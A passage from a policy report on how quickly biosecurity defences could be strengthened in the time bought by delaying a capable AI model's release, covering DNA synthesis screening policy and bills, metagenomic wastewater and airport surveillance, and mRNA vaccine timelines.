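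The policy is weakest on funding. It makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding" and guarantees no budget for them. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told *Science* that NIST has to do a great deal in a very short time without knowing whether the money will come. Since the other steps depend on NIST's standards, a shortage of staff there would delay the whole policy.

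The government's record is also a reason to doubt the October 2027 date. It postponed the start of the 2024 framework and missed the 2025 order's deadline by more than a year. Eleven days before the October 2026 standard was due, it had still not issued the guidance it had promised for that standard.

### Who and what the policy misses

The biosecurity experts whom *Science* interviewed mostly welcomed the policy. Endy regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make DNA harder to misuse, though he finds some of the key wording vague, including the rule on sequence length. He also expects the policy to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers.

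Their largest concern is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers might screen everyone to avoid running two ordering systems, and Esvelt hopes that many will. But nothing obliges them to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI points out that the policy's preamble acknowledges the problem of responsible firms competing with firms that skip safeguards. The policy says that agencies should implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but includes no means of achieving this.

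The policy's effect therefore depends on which suppliers were not already screening. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium already screen, so the policy mainly requires them to use verified software, keep records for longer and report more. It should make the most difference at suppliers that serve federally funded laboratories without screening properly, because they would lose those customers. There seems to be no public estimate of the number of such suppliers, or of the share of orders from privately funded buyers.

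Machines already in laboratories are another gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the policy covers only new synthesizers, while many older ones remain in use. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require either. If laboratories keep a machine for eight years, about one in eight is replaced each year, so most machines would still lack the new controls when the policy takes full effect. A buy-back programme could speed up replacement, but without one, a few extra months would do little to reduce the number of older machines in use.

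Gronvall also notes that the policy applies only in the United States, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals for a pandemic, whatever its origin.

### Attempts to cover everyone

Only a law could cover every supplier on the American market, and a law would also be harder to undo. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (July 2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warned of "policy whiplash" between administrations, which would weaken suppliers' reasons to invest in screening. ARI wanted Congress to write the requirement into law, with a process for updating the technical rules without new legislation. A later president can revise the 2026 policy, just as Trump replaced Biden's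 framework.

Two bipartisan bills are before Congress. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar supports it. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers. It would also set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and require a review of existing federal biosecurity powers. The House bill, H.R. 10197, is presumably the one that ChinaTalk describes as narrower and attributes to the Republican August Pfluger and the Democrat Chrissy Houlahan.

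These bills have unusually broad support. ARI (2026) lists a letter to the White House from five Republicans and five Democrats, and notes that the administration's AI Action Plan also includes screening. On 3 June 2026, researchers, technologists and former officials published an open letter calling for mandatory screening (GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to a page of the same title by FAI (2026), one of the organisations behind the letter.

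Supporting this costs the AI companies little because, as ChinaTalk says, the burden falls mainly on DNA makers and hardly at all on model developers. The signatures of leaders of American synthesis companies are more significant, because their companies would have to do the work. NTI also reports that major synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole American market. They have a commercial reason to do so, because they already pay for screening and a law would make their competitors pay for it too.

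Despite broad support, compulsory screening had not become law by mid-November 2026. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and Congress to pass the merged bill early in its next term, which starts in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI suggests giving the Department of Commerce one year from enactment to issue binding rules. If Congress passed a law in March 2027 and Commerce used the full year, the rules would appear in March 2028. With a phase-in as long as the present one, they would take full effect around February 2029. Hopkins names congressional gridlock among the main obstacles, so even this timetable may be optimistic.

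### Suppliers in other countries

An American law would not cover foreign suppliers' sales outside the United States. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk, though its share of orders could be larger or smaller. ChinaTalk argues that screening should be on the agenda of the American–Chinese talks on AI because it is fairly easy to verify and neither country has a strong reason to oppose it.

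Hopkins is more hopeful about market pressure. Foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet American standards, and many might then screen all their orders, even without a treaty. This seems plausible for large exporters, but it does not help with suppliers that sell only in their own country or to buyers who want to avoid checks.

Other governments are also at an early stage. Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. ARI notes that by January 2026 the European Commission had included gene synthesis screening in a proposed biotechnology law. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before it becomes binding, and companies normally get time to comply after that. Hopkins also lists New Zealand among the countries with initiatives. None of these provides a completed case to compare with the American one, so the estimates of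 lead time here rest on one country.

### Targets for 2030

In the June 2026 strategy from the Institute for Progress (IFP), Monrad and colleagues call for more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of providers to catch realistic test orders. They say that buying DNA should remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers, and that policies and published information should make it hard for an attacker to tell which companies might let an order through.

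The first two targets help explain the last. If 80% of companies screen, and 90% of those recognise a dangerous test order, 72% of all companies would stop it. The other 28% would be a serious weakness if anyone could look up which companies they were. The 72% figure assumes that the 90% refers only to companies that screen, which the wording leaves unclear. Like ChinaTalk's figure for China, it counts companies, not orders, so a few large suppliers could make the share of orders screened much higher.

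Full force in October 2027 means only that federally funded buyers must use listed suppliers. The strategy allows until 2030 for 80% of companies to screen orders.

### Time spent deciding and time spent implementing

Since the executive order of October 2023, the American government has spent about as long deciding on rules as it has allowed for implementing them.

| Period | What happened | Months |
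|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to April 2024 | OSTP wrote the first framework | 6 |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | Suppliers and universities prepared for it | 12 |
| May 2025 to November 2026 | The White House decided on and wrote a replacement | 18 |
| November 2026 to October 2027 | The new policy takes effect in phases (planned) | 11 |

Decisions and drafting account for 24 of these 47 months, and implementation for 23. Counted from the 2010 guidance, the full period is 17 years, and the two phases of implementation make up about a ninth of it. Screening was voluntary for most of the rest.

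The even split also makes the process look better than it was, because the first year of preparation led to a framework that had been in effect for nine days when the president ordered its replacement. The effort was probably not all wasted, since suppliers can reuse the customer checks and records they set up. But if the White House had kept the framework and strengthened it, NIST could have started on its standards in 2025.

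Open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. If a dangerous capability appears in a closed model on the day a government starts one of these steps, a six-month release delay would give the government 10 to 13 months before an open-weight model with the same capability is public. A twelve-month delay would give it 16 to 19 months.

| Starting point | Months to full force | With a six-month delay | With a twelve-month delay |
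|---|---|---|---|
| Policy already published | 11 | Between 1 month late and 2 months early | 5–8 months early |
| Order signed, policy written in the 3 months allowed | 14 | 1–4 months late | 2–5 months early |
| Order signed, policy written in the 18 months it took | 29 | 16–19 months late | 10–13 months late |
| Law covering all suppliers has just passed | about 23 | 10–13 months late | 4–7 months late |

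Implementing a published policy fits these delays fairly well. With a six-month delay, the policy could take effect before the weights are public instead of after, and twelve months would leave room for NIST to run late. A delay would be most useful if Congress funded NIST at the start, because the other steps can't proceed without that money. Even then, verified screening would cover only federally funded buyers, not private buyers or older machines.

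The political stage is much less predictable. The White House gave itself three months to replace the framework and took 18, longer than a delay of six or twelve months would have covered. A delay might hurry politicians along, because it comes with a public warning and an end date, but it might also remove the pressure to act by making the danger seem further away. Even when people agree, they can achieve little in a few months. Five months after the open letter of June 2026, the government had a policy tied to its own research money, and the bills to cover everyone else had still not passed.

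## Building metagenomic surveillance for unknown pathogens

DNA screening is meant to stop an attack before anyone makes the pathogen. If that fails, or if a new disease emerges naturally, the next defence is to find the pathogen while few people have caught it. Most laboratory tests cannot find an unknown pathogen, because they detect only what their designers chose. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a virus nobody was looking for.

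An American research network already does metagenomic surveillance every week, and Britain is trying it in hospitals, but neither country has a full national system. Expanding an existing network can take only months, but building a national system would take years, and the American government is cutting funding for the programmes such a system would build on.

### From a sample to a decision

The usual test for a known virus is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). A laboratory adds short pieces of DNA that bind only to the chosen virus's genetic material, and the reaction copies the matching stretch until there is enough to measure. PCR is fast, cheap and sensitive, but a laboratory can't design the test without knowing part of the virus's sequence.

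Metagenomic surveillance takes more steps:

1. Staff collect wastewater, nasal swabs or samples from hospital patients.
2. A laboratory extracts the DNA and RNA, and may remove some of the human and bacterial material.
3. A sequencing machine turns the fragments into reads, which are short strings of genetic letters.
4. Software compares the reads with databases of known organisms. It flags any that match a dangerous pathogen, show signs of genetic engineering or look unfamiliar in a worrying way.
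5. Specialists check the flags. *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China*, a study of Chinese wastewater, recommends taking another sample and confirming the result with a second method, such as PCR.
6. Health officials decide what to do.

The sequence can help with the fifth step. In November 2025 a network that includes the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found mumps in wastewater downstream from an international airport. The virus didn't match the strains then circulating, but it exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States. The likely source was a traveller who had recently had the vaccine (SecureBio, 2026). A PCR test for mumps might only have shown that the virus was present.

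Each type of sample has drawbacks. Wastewater covers everyone connected to a sewer, including people who feel well or never see a doctor, but very little of the genetic material in it comes from human pathogens. Nasal swabs contain much more respiratory virus, but staff have to recruit volunteers. Hospital samples come with information about the patient's illness, but a pathogen shows up in them only after it has made somebody ill enough to need treatment.

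### How many people catch the virus before an alarm

The sensitivity of wastewater sequencing depends on a simple calculation:

expected pathogen reads = total reads × the pathogen's share of the genetic material

While infections are rare, the pathogen's share of sequencing reads rises in proportion to the number of people who have recently caught it. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated this share in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* by comparing data from earlier wastewater studies with infection rates at the time. When 1% of people caught SARS-CoV-2 in a week, between 0.4 and 240 of every billion reads came from the virus, depending on the study.

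Suppose a laboratory reads a billion fragments from one city's wastewater every week. On the most favourable estimate, it would find 240 reads of a SARS-CoV-2-like virus in a week when 1% of the city caught it, and 24 in a week when 0.1% did. Grimm and colleagues count a virus as detected once the total over all weeks reaches 100 reads. Because each week's reads are proportional to new infections, the total depends on the share of the city that has ever caught the virus.

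They calculated how many reads a laboratory would need each week to detect the virus by the time 1% of people had caught it. The other columns below are scaled in proportion to that number.

| Origin of the data | Weekly reads needed to detect at 1% | Share infected at detection, with 1 billion reads a week | Infections in a city of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, most sensitive study | 430 million | 0.43% | 4,300 |
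| California, second study | 1.7 billion | 1.7% | 17,000 |
| Ohio | 260 billion | No detection in time | – |

The large differences probably come from how much rainwater dilutes the sample, how much the viruses decay on the way to the treatment plant, and how well the laboratory's methods preserve them. The threshold of 100 reads is also an assumption. If analysts could recognise a new virus from 10 reads, they would detect it after a tenth as many infections.

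How early a laboratory can detect a virus also depends on the type of virus. The two Californian studies imply that a laboratory using the same billion reads would detect a norovirus-like stomach virus after fewer than 100 infections per million people, because infected people shed so much of it into the sewers. Influenza is much harder to detect. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System* estimates that it would typically take three very large sequencing runs a week to flag a virus that sheds like influenza A before about 2% of people have caught it.

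Analysts need less evidence to identify a known virus than a new one. They already have the measles genome, for example, so a few matching reads may be enough to identify it. SecureBio's network identified measles from what appears to have been a single case among more than a million people, but SecureBio cautions that nobody has counted how many measles cases the network missed.

### The value of a week

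The virus keeps spreading while the laboratory works. If infections double every seven days and the result takes seven days, the 4,300 infections in the most favourable example become 8,600 by the time of the alarm. If the result took three days, the figure would be about 5,800.

If an alarm comes a week earlier, the number of infections at the time of the alarm is lower by a factor of 2^(7/T), where T is the doubling time in days. That means half as many infections if the doubling time is seven days, and a quarter as many if it is three and a half.

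More sequencing can also lead to earlier detection, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the number of reads brings detection forward by the time infections take to double, and ten times as many reads brings it forward by a little over three doubling times. If infections double every seven days, a laboratory gains as much time by delivering results a week sooner as by doubling its sequencing.

### What better sensitivity costs

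At the prices Grimm and colleagues used, monitoring one site well enough to detect a SARS-CoV-2-like virus at 1% would cost $144,000 to $271,000 a year based on the Californian data, or $11.8 million based on the Ohio data. Detecting it at 0.01% would cost about $2 million to $8 million based on the Californian data.

In April 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory put the price of sequencing at under $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of its estimate two years earlier. (A read pair is one fragment read from both ends, and the examples here count it as one read.) At that price, sequencing a billion read pairs a week from one site would cost under $52,000 a year, not counting staff and laboratory work.

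Laboratories can also save money with hybrid capture, which uses probes to pull out a fixed panel of viruses before sequencing. Grimm and colleagues estimated that this cut the annual cost of detecting a SARS-CoV-2-like virus at 0.01% from about $2 million to $69,000 in one study, and from $7.9 million to $287,000 in another. But it works this well only for viruses on the panel, and it may make unknown ones harder to find.

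Mixing swabs from many people avoids that drawback. According to SecureBio's *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection*, a pool of 100 nasal swabs is typically 20 times as sensitive per read as wastewater, and a pool of 400 is 485 times as sensitive. But if one person in 1,000 is infected, a random pool of 400 has about a two-thirds chance of including nobody with the virus, and extra sequencing cannot detect a virus that isn't in the pool. A swab programme therefore needs a steady supply of volunteers. SecureBio's Boston programme had collected more than 16,000 swabs by March 2026, three-quarters of them in the latest respiratory season.

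### Expanding a research network

The Nucleic Acid Observatory began as a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is now SecureBio Detection, part of SecureBio. It and its partners run CASPER, the Coalition for Agnostic Sequencing of Pathogens from Environmental Reservoirs. The network's preprint, *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026), covers 1,206 samples collected between December 2023 and December 2025 at 27 sites in nine states. The sites serve 13 million people, or about 4% of Americans. The laboratories sequenced about a billion read pairs per sample.

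Much of this growth came quickly once there was money. In April 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) announced a $3 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy for one year of expansion. *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) reports that the Observatory's two main laboratories sequenced 487 billion read pairs in the second quarter, twice as many as in the first, and that the network had added six sewer areas in four states. Some of the increase probably began before the grant. Lungfish (2026), a related wastewater project, had expanded weekly sequencing to 30 sites in 11 states by February 2026.

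Results have been slower to improve. CASPER's fastest alarm so far took seven days, from collecting a sample on 9 March 2026 to calling a local health department about measles on 16 March. SecureBio thinks it can reach five days, and eventually three with a lot more investment. It uses AI models to check suspicious reads, which has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80%. The growing volume of data might otherwise have overwhelmed them.

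Even a fast network can only find a virus where it takes samples. If an outbreak starts in a city outside CASPER, then by the time the virus shows up at a monitored site, it may have infected a far larger share of the national population than the 0.43% in the example. Extra sequencing at existing sites doesn't solve this, so the network also needs more sites.

### Starting an airport programme

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance programme shows how long it can take to build surveillance from nothing. *Leveraging a Strategic Public–Private Partnership* (Friedman, Morfino and Ernst, 2025) traces the programme to early 2021, when American officials wanted early samples of new coronavirus variants entering the country. The CDC found a company that had switched from offering manicures and massages in airports to COVID-19 testing, and the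 biotechnology company Ginkgo joined to do the sequencing.

The pilot began at three airports on 29 September 2021, roughly six to nine months after the idea was conceived. When scientists identified the Omicron variant that November, the programme expanded within days. It then detected two Omicron subvariants six weeks before anyone else reported them. The median number of volunteers rose from 535 a week in the pilot to 7,249 a week in the first eight months of 2024. By then the programme was also collecting wastewater from aircraft, which had required a new collection device and negotiations with airlines, airports and ground crews.

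The programme has kept growing. In January, CDC (2026) announced that more than a million travellers had taken part and that the programme had analysed over 2,600 samples of aircraft wastewater. It had also reported a new influenza strain seven days before the next public report of it.

However, these successes involved known viruses. By August 2024 the programme was using PCR, sequencing aimed at particular viruses and, for wastewater, a panel of up to 66 viruses. It delivered PCR results in one to two days and whole genomes within ten days. It already has volunteers, staff with airport clearance and a supply of samples, but would need broader sequencing to find an unknown virus. IFP says the CDC's funding was restricted to targeted tests, so the programme lacked broader sequencing for budgetary as well as technical reasons.

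### Building national coverage, and losing it

The CDC launched its National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020 to track COVID-19. Adalja, Cicero and colleagues report in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (2026) that the agency spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from fiscal year 2020 to 2025. Most of this, well over a billion dollars in total, went to wastewater, and the rest paid for programmes such as the one at airports. Even during a pandemic, the wastewater money, which was mostly emergency funding, supported about 1,500 sites that covered only 45% of the population to some degree.

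Funding then fell to about $155 million in 2026, and the president requested only $70 million for 2027. The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the system still had about 1,300 sites representing 144 million Americans, or roughly 42% of the population, but that many sites might not have funding beyond the autumn. If sites close and trained staff leave, any time gained by delaying a model's release would first have to be spent replacing them before the system could expand.

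Most of these sites use PCR, but a metagenomic programme could use the same samples and sewer agreements. A programme in Houston can sequence wastewater for as little as $500 a sample. Adalja and colleagues calculate that at this price, testing 1,000 sewer areas twice a week would cost $52 million a year, about a seventh of the old budget but three-quarters of the 2027 request. The estimate may overstate the sensitivity of this testing, because at the Observatory's 2025 price, $500 bought only a little over half a billion read pairs, excluding the cost of laboratory work.

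IFP proposes a different national system, which would concentrate on travellers and patients. It would take two to three years and cost up to $100 million a year, including:

- $44 million for swabs at 20 airports, to detect a respiratory virus before it infects 0.015% of air travellers
- $10 million for aircraft wastewater at six airports, to detect a virus before it infects 0.04% of travellers
- $26 million for samples from patients with respiratory illness whose PCR tests found nothing

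These sensitivities come from simulations and apply to air travellers, so they aren't comparable with the 0.43% of a whole city. IFP wants the money to go to Biothreat Radar, a CDC system in the administration's budget request. It is meant to deliver results within 24 hours, but as of May 2026 it was still a proposal.

### British hospitals

Britain's programme relies mainly on samples from patients. Guy's and St Thomas', a group of London hospitals, sequences samples from people with severe respiratory infections to help doctors choose treatments. The hospitals had worked on this for more than four years when the government announced an expansion to 30 NHS sites, according to its *UK to create world first early warning system for pandemics*.

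The expansion is still a pilot. Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust's *Respiratory Metagenomics Expansion Programme* (2026), a contract notice from February, puts its value at about £6.95 million, or roughly £230,000 per site. A separate pilot, mSCAPE, explores how to use metagenomic data from hospitals and other sources for public health. UKHSA, the British health security agency, launched it with NHS and university partners after about a year of development.

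Since the tests help patients, hospitals have a reason to keep running them even when there is no outbreak. The tests also occasionally produce public-health warnings. Oxford Nanopore, which makes the sequencing machines, says about 3% of the pathogens found in critical care in the London pilot led to a notification to infection-control or public-health bodies.

But people in intensive care may have caught a virus weeks earlier. *A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring* simulated outbreaks reaching England and Wales, and found that testing aircraft wastewater could lead to an earlier first detection. A national programme would therefore benefit from using both wastewater testing and intensive care monitoring.

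### Months to expand, years to build

The dates suggest very different lead times for different kinds of progress.

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Double the sequencing in a running network | 3 months |
| Start an airport programme at three airports | 6–9 months |
| Expand metagenomic wastewater testing from its first samples to 27 sites | 2 years |
| Build IFP's national system | 2–3 years, if funded |
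| Develop a hospital service before national expansion | More than 4 years |

A network that is already running could double its sequencing within the open-weight lag, without any release delay, if it received the money immediately. A three-month delay would give defenders seven to ten months in total, which is enough to start something like the first airport programme. Even with a twelve-month delay, the weights would be public before IFP's national system was complete.

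A surveillance network is useful before it is finished, unlike a DNA screening law, which does little until it takes effect. Each new site can produce data as soon as it opens, so a few extra months could improve coverage if money and laboratory capacity are ready. During the pandemic, officials could use emergency funds and companies that already worked in airports. A government that first had to pass a budget, hire staff and negotiate access could get through a six-month delay without opening a site.

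A national system also needs agreements about data. US federal agencies do not always share results with one another, and Adalja and colleagues say a process led by the White House will probably have to resolve this. Some airport data never reach the nearest city's health department. Metagenomic sequencing also picks up human DNA, so the agreements have to protect privacy. Laboratories use different methods and report their results differently, which makes it hard to compare sites.

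### A rule for acting on alarms

Health departments also need to know in advance who checks an alarm, who has authority to act and what evidence justifies each measure. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) says that there is no standard framework for these decisions.

It describes what happened in 2025 without one. A contractor found coronavirus fragments and apparently synthetic genetic material in American wastewater, and could not rule out something malicious. Health officials received a highly technical report just before a holiday weekend. Experts took several days to establish that the material was contamination from the laboratory. In a real outbreak that doubled every week, a one-week delay at this stage would cancel the benefit of doubling the sequencing.

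False alarms will become more common as networks grow. If 1,000 sites each send one sample a week, an error in one sample per 1,000 would produce about one false alarm a week, while a new pandemic virus might not appear for years. Officials who have to investigate all of these alarms urgently may start to ignore them. Johns Hopkins says that false alarms from BioWatch, an American programme to detect biological attacks, damaged the trust of state and local partners.

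Officials can settle some cases quickly from context. Anthrax bacteria occur naturally in the soil in parts of Texas, so finding them in wastewater there would not be surprising. A detection of Nipah virus in Nashville would more likely be a laboratory error, and officials should repeat the test before doing anything else. A written rule could cover such cases, and training exercises could show whether people can follow it.

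PulseNet, an American network that tracks food poisoning, offers a successful precedent. It introduced whole-genome sequencing in phases, with common methods, shared data and trained staff in each state. Johns Hopkins recommends developing the rules for metagenomic alarms alongside the technology. Drafting these rules requires no factory and little equipment, so a release delay of several months could help. Training staff in every state would take longer.

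### Whether an early alarm is worth paying for

An alarm does not protect anyone by itself, so critics can reasonably ask whether governments would do more good by spending the money on vaccines or protective equipment. In the most favourable example, 0.86% of the city has caught the virus by the time the result arrives. If that share kept doubling every seven days, the virus would reach everyone in about seven weeks, although in practice it would slow down as fewer people remained to infect. An alarm one week earlier would leave eight weeks, which is too short for a new vaccine if the response takes many months, but the extra week could matter for handing out stockpiled respirators.

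An alarm also makes other detection cheaper, because once laboratories know part of the new virus's sequence, they can design a PCR test for it and use it at many more sites. SecureBio thinks no other method can match PCR for scaling up quickly against a specific target, and is discussing how to make a validated test available sooner. With such a test, officials could find out where the virus has spread and concentrate other measures there. Bradshaw argues in a report for the Nucleic Acid Observatory that detection would bring major benefits even after one person in 1,000, or one in 100, had caught the virus.

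Early detection may also deter attackers. Steph Guerra of RAND suggests that safeguards on AI models would do little to slow a state with a biological weapons programme, but that such a state might be deterred if others could detect an attack early and trace it to its source. Sequencing alone may not be able to identify who was responsible.

How much metagenomic surveillance helps depends heavily on the disease. If a virus quickly makes many people seriously ill, doctors may notice it without a sequencing network. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* found that environmental sampling detected simulated outbreaks fastest, but its advantage shrank when the disease was highly transmissible or caused more symptoms.

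The Nucleic Acid Observatory is most concerned about the opposite case, a virus that spreads faster than HIV but, like HIV, causes few recognisable symptoms for a long time. Without sequencing, many people could catch it before anyone knew to respond. Such a virus might also spread more slowly than influenza. If infections doubled monthly, the alarm in the same example would leave about seven months instead of seven weeks.

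## Developing and producing mRNA vaccines

mRNA vaccines are the fastest to design. In January 2020, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) finalised the design of a COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. It took almost eleven more months for a government to authorise an mRNA vaccine, because companies had to test their vaccines on people and learn to mass-produce them. Some of that work can happen before an outbreak if someone funds it.

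### From a sequence to a vial

Many older vaccines contain a weakened or killed virus, which the manufacturer has to grow. An mRNA vaccine instead contains messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins. When the mRNA encodes a protein from the surface of a virus, the recipient's cells make that protein for a short time and the immune system learns to recognise it.

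Production has five main steps:

1. Scientists choose the viral protein and write the mRNA sequence for it on a computer.
2. The manufacturer makes a DNA template of that sequence.
3. Enzymes copy the template into mRNA in a tank, without any living cells.
4. Workers purify the mRNA and mix it with lipids, fatty molecules that form a protective particle around it and carry it into cells.
5. They filter the liquid, fill vials with it and test every batch.

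Each new mRNA vaccine needs a new sequence, but the equipment and most of the ingredients stay the same. A company with a working factory can therefore start on a new vaccine within days. It still has to know which protein to encode and in what shape, and finding that out can take years of research on related viruses. Scientists sequenced HIV in the mid-1980s, but there is still no vaccine against it.

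### Where the time went in 2020

Two mRNA vaccines, one from Moderna and one from Pfizer and BioNTech, went through the stages at almost the same pace.

| Date | Step | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and NIH settle their design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for a trial | 27 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
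| 27 July | Both efficacy trials begin | 198 |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce their first efficacy result | 303 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| 11 December | The United States authorises it | 335 |
| 25 May 2021 | Half of American adults are fully vaccinated | 500 |

Testing on people, from the first volunteer to the first efficacy result, took 238 of the 326 days before authorisation, or 73%. The early trials, which looked for side effects and the right dose, account for 133 of those days. The efficacy trials together enrolled more than 70,000 people. Half received a placebo, and the researchers waited until enough participants had caught COVID-19 to compare the two groups. The wait was short because the virus was spreading widely in the United States that autumn. In a smaller outbreak, the same trial could take much longer.

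Production could have added many more months, but governments avoided this by paying companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026) puts the cost of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme, at $18 billion. Britain and the United States both began vaccinating within a week of authorisation. Even so, it took 174 days from the first authorisation to fully vaccinate half of American adults.

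Counting from the sequence also leaves out earlier research. Scientists had studied coronaviruses after SARS broke out in 2003 and MERS emerged in 2012. They knew that the spike protein on the virus's surface was the right target, and by 2017 they had found two small changes that hold it in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. Both mRNA vaccines used these changes. Moderna was already working with NIH on a MERS vaccine, had tested other mRNA vaccines on people and had its own factory. Two days would probably not have been enough to design a vaccine against a virus from a family that few people had studied.

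### What the 100 Days Mission counts

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, proposed cutting vaccine development time from 326 days to 100. The G7 governments took up the idea and extended it to tests and treatments. The United States set the same target for vaccines in its 2022 biodefence strategy.

According to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), the vaccine goal is emergency authorisation and readiness for production at scale. The goal doesn't include vaccinating the population. Meeting it on the COVID-19 timetable would have brought the first authorisation forward by 226 days but would not by itself have shortened the 174 days that followed.

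It is less clear when the 100 days start. The report refers in one place to the day a pandemic threat is declared and in another to a public health emergency of international concern, which the World Health Organization (WHO) formally declares. WHO declared one for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, 19 days after scientists published the virus's sequence. Any time a virus spreads before the declaration is in addition to the 100 days.

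Most of the time saved would have to come from testing. In an invented 100-day schedule, a company might take 40 days to make and check a first batch, 10 days to look for early side effects and 45 days to run an efficacy trial, leaving five days for the regulator's review. Ten days to look for early side effects would be reasonable only if the company had already tested a very similar vaccine on people.

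The efficacy trial is harder to shorten. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked companies to follow at least half of their participants for two months after the last dose. Pfizer gave its two doses three weeks apart, so this rule alone required about 80 days from the first injection. Authorising a vaccine in 100 days under that rule would leave about 20 days for everything else, including recruitment. To authorise a vaccine that quickly, regulators would have to accept less follow-up, at least for the people in most danger, and would know less about rare side effects when vaccination began.

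Regulators could also accept a correlate of protection as evidence instead of infection counts. This is a measurable immune response, such as an antibody level, that predicts whether a vaccinated person is protected. Regulators already approve yearly strain changes in flu vaccines without a new efficacy trial. With an unfamiliar virus, nobody may know what antibody level is enough, although research on related viruses could provide a first estimate.

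A hundred days is still a long time in a fast outbreak. If infections double every seven days and nothing slows them, they multiply more than 16,000-fold in that time, compared with about tenfold if they double every month. A vaccine that takes 100 days is therefore most useful against a slow virus, or against a fast one that other measures have slowed.

### What can be ready before an outbreak

Part of each task can be done before a new pathogen appears, and part must wait for it.

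| Area | Before an outbreak | After the pathogen appears |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Study each virus family and test a prototype vaccine on people | Adapt the prototype to the new sequence |
| Trials | Agree the protocol, prepare hospitals and train staff | Recruit participants and measure protection |
| Production | Build or reserve factories, and stock lipids and enzymes | Make and check the new vaccine |
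| Authorisation | Agree what evidence is enough and review the shared manufacturing process | Review the new results |

A prototype vaccine targets one member of a virus family, so that scientists can adapt it when a related virus causes an outbreak. Developing one mainly teaches scientists which protein works, what dose people tolerate and how their immune systems respond. Nabi objects that such plans assume a natural pathogen, while an attacker might use one designed to defeat prepared countermeasures. This objection is stronger against stockpiles of finished products than against mRNA vaccines, because scientists can design the final mRNA vaccine after they have the pathogen's sequence. But a prototype would help less if the pathogen differed greatly from every known family.

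The Secretariat concluded in its January 2026 report that the 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Vaccines are further along than tests or treatments, but each area in the table has gaps.

Prototype vaccines are advancing slowly. CEPI's projects involve 13 virus families, but its partners have not yet agreed on how to design and manage a shared library of prototypes. Only three vaccine candidates for the diseases the Secretariat tracks moved to a later phase of trials between its last two scorecards. Funders also tend to wait for a crisis. In 2024 they spent $1.5 billion on COVID-19 research and development but only $50 million on H5N1 bird flu, which was already spreading among American poultry and dairy cattle and had infected some people. The Secretariat compares the H5N1 spending with spending on SARS and MERS before 2020.

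Trial networks lack steady funding between epidemics and are short of data managers and statisticians. WHO, CEPI and others are piloting protocols that regulators approve in advance, so that a trial can begin as soon as an outbreak is detected. Many regulators have too few staff who can assess mRNA vaccines. Manufacturers in Africa supply only 1% of the continent's vaccine demand, and manufacturers in poorer countries often wait a long time for enzymes and lipids.

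The Secretariat describes the system's arrangements for rapid activation as under-tested. The Secretariat's mandate to monitor progress ends in March 2027.

### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in May 2026 has tested some of these arrangements. The cause is the Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus. The Ervebo vaccine is licensed for the better-known virus, but there was no licensed vaccine for Bundibugyo.

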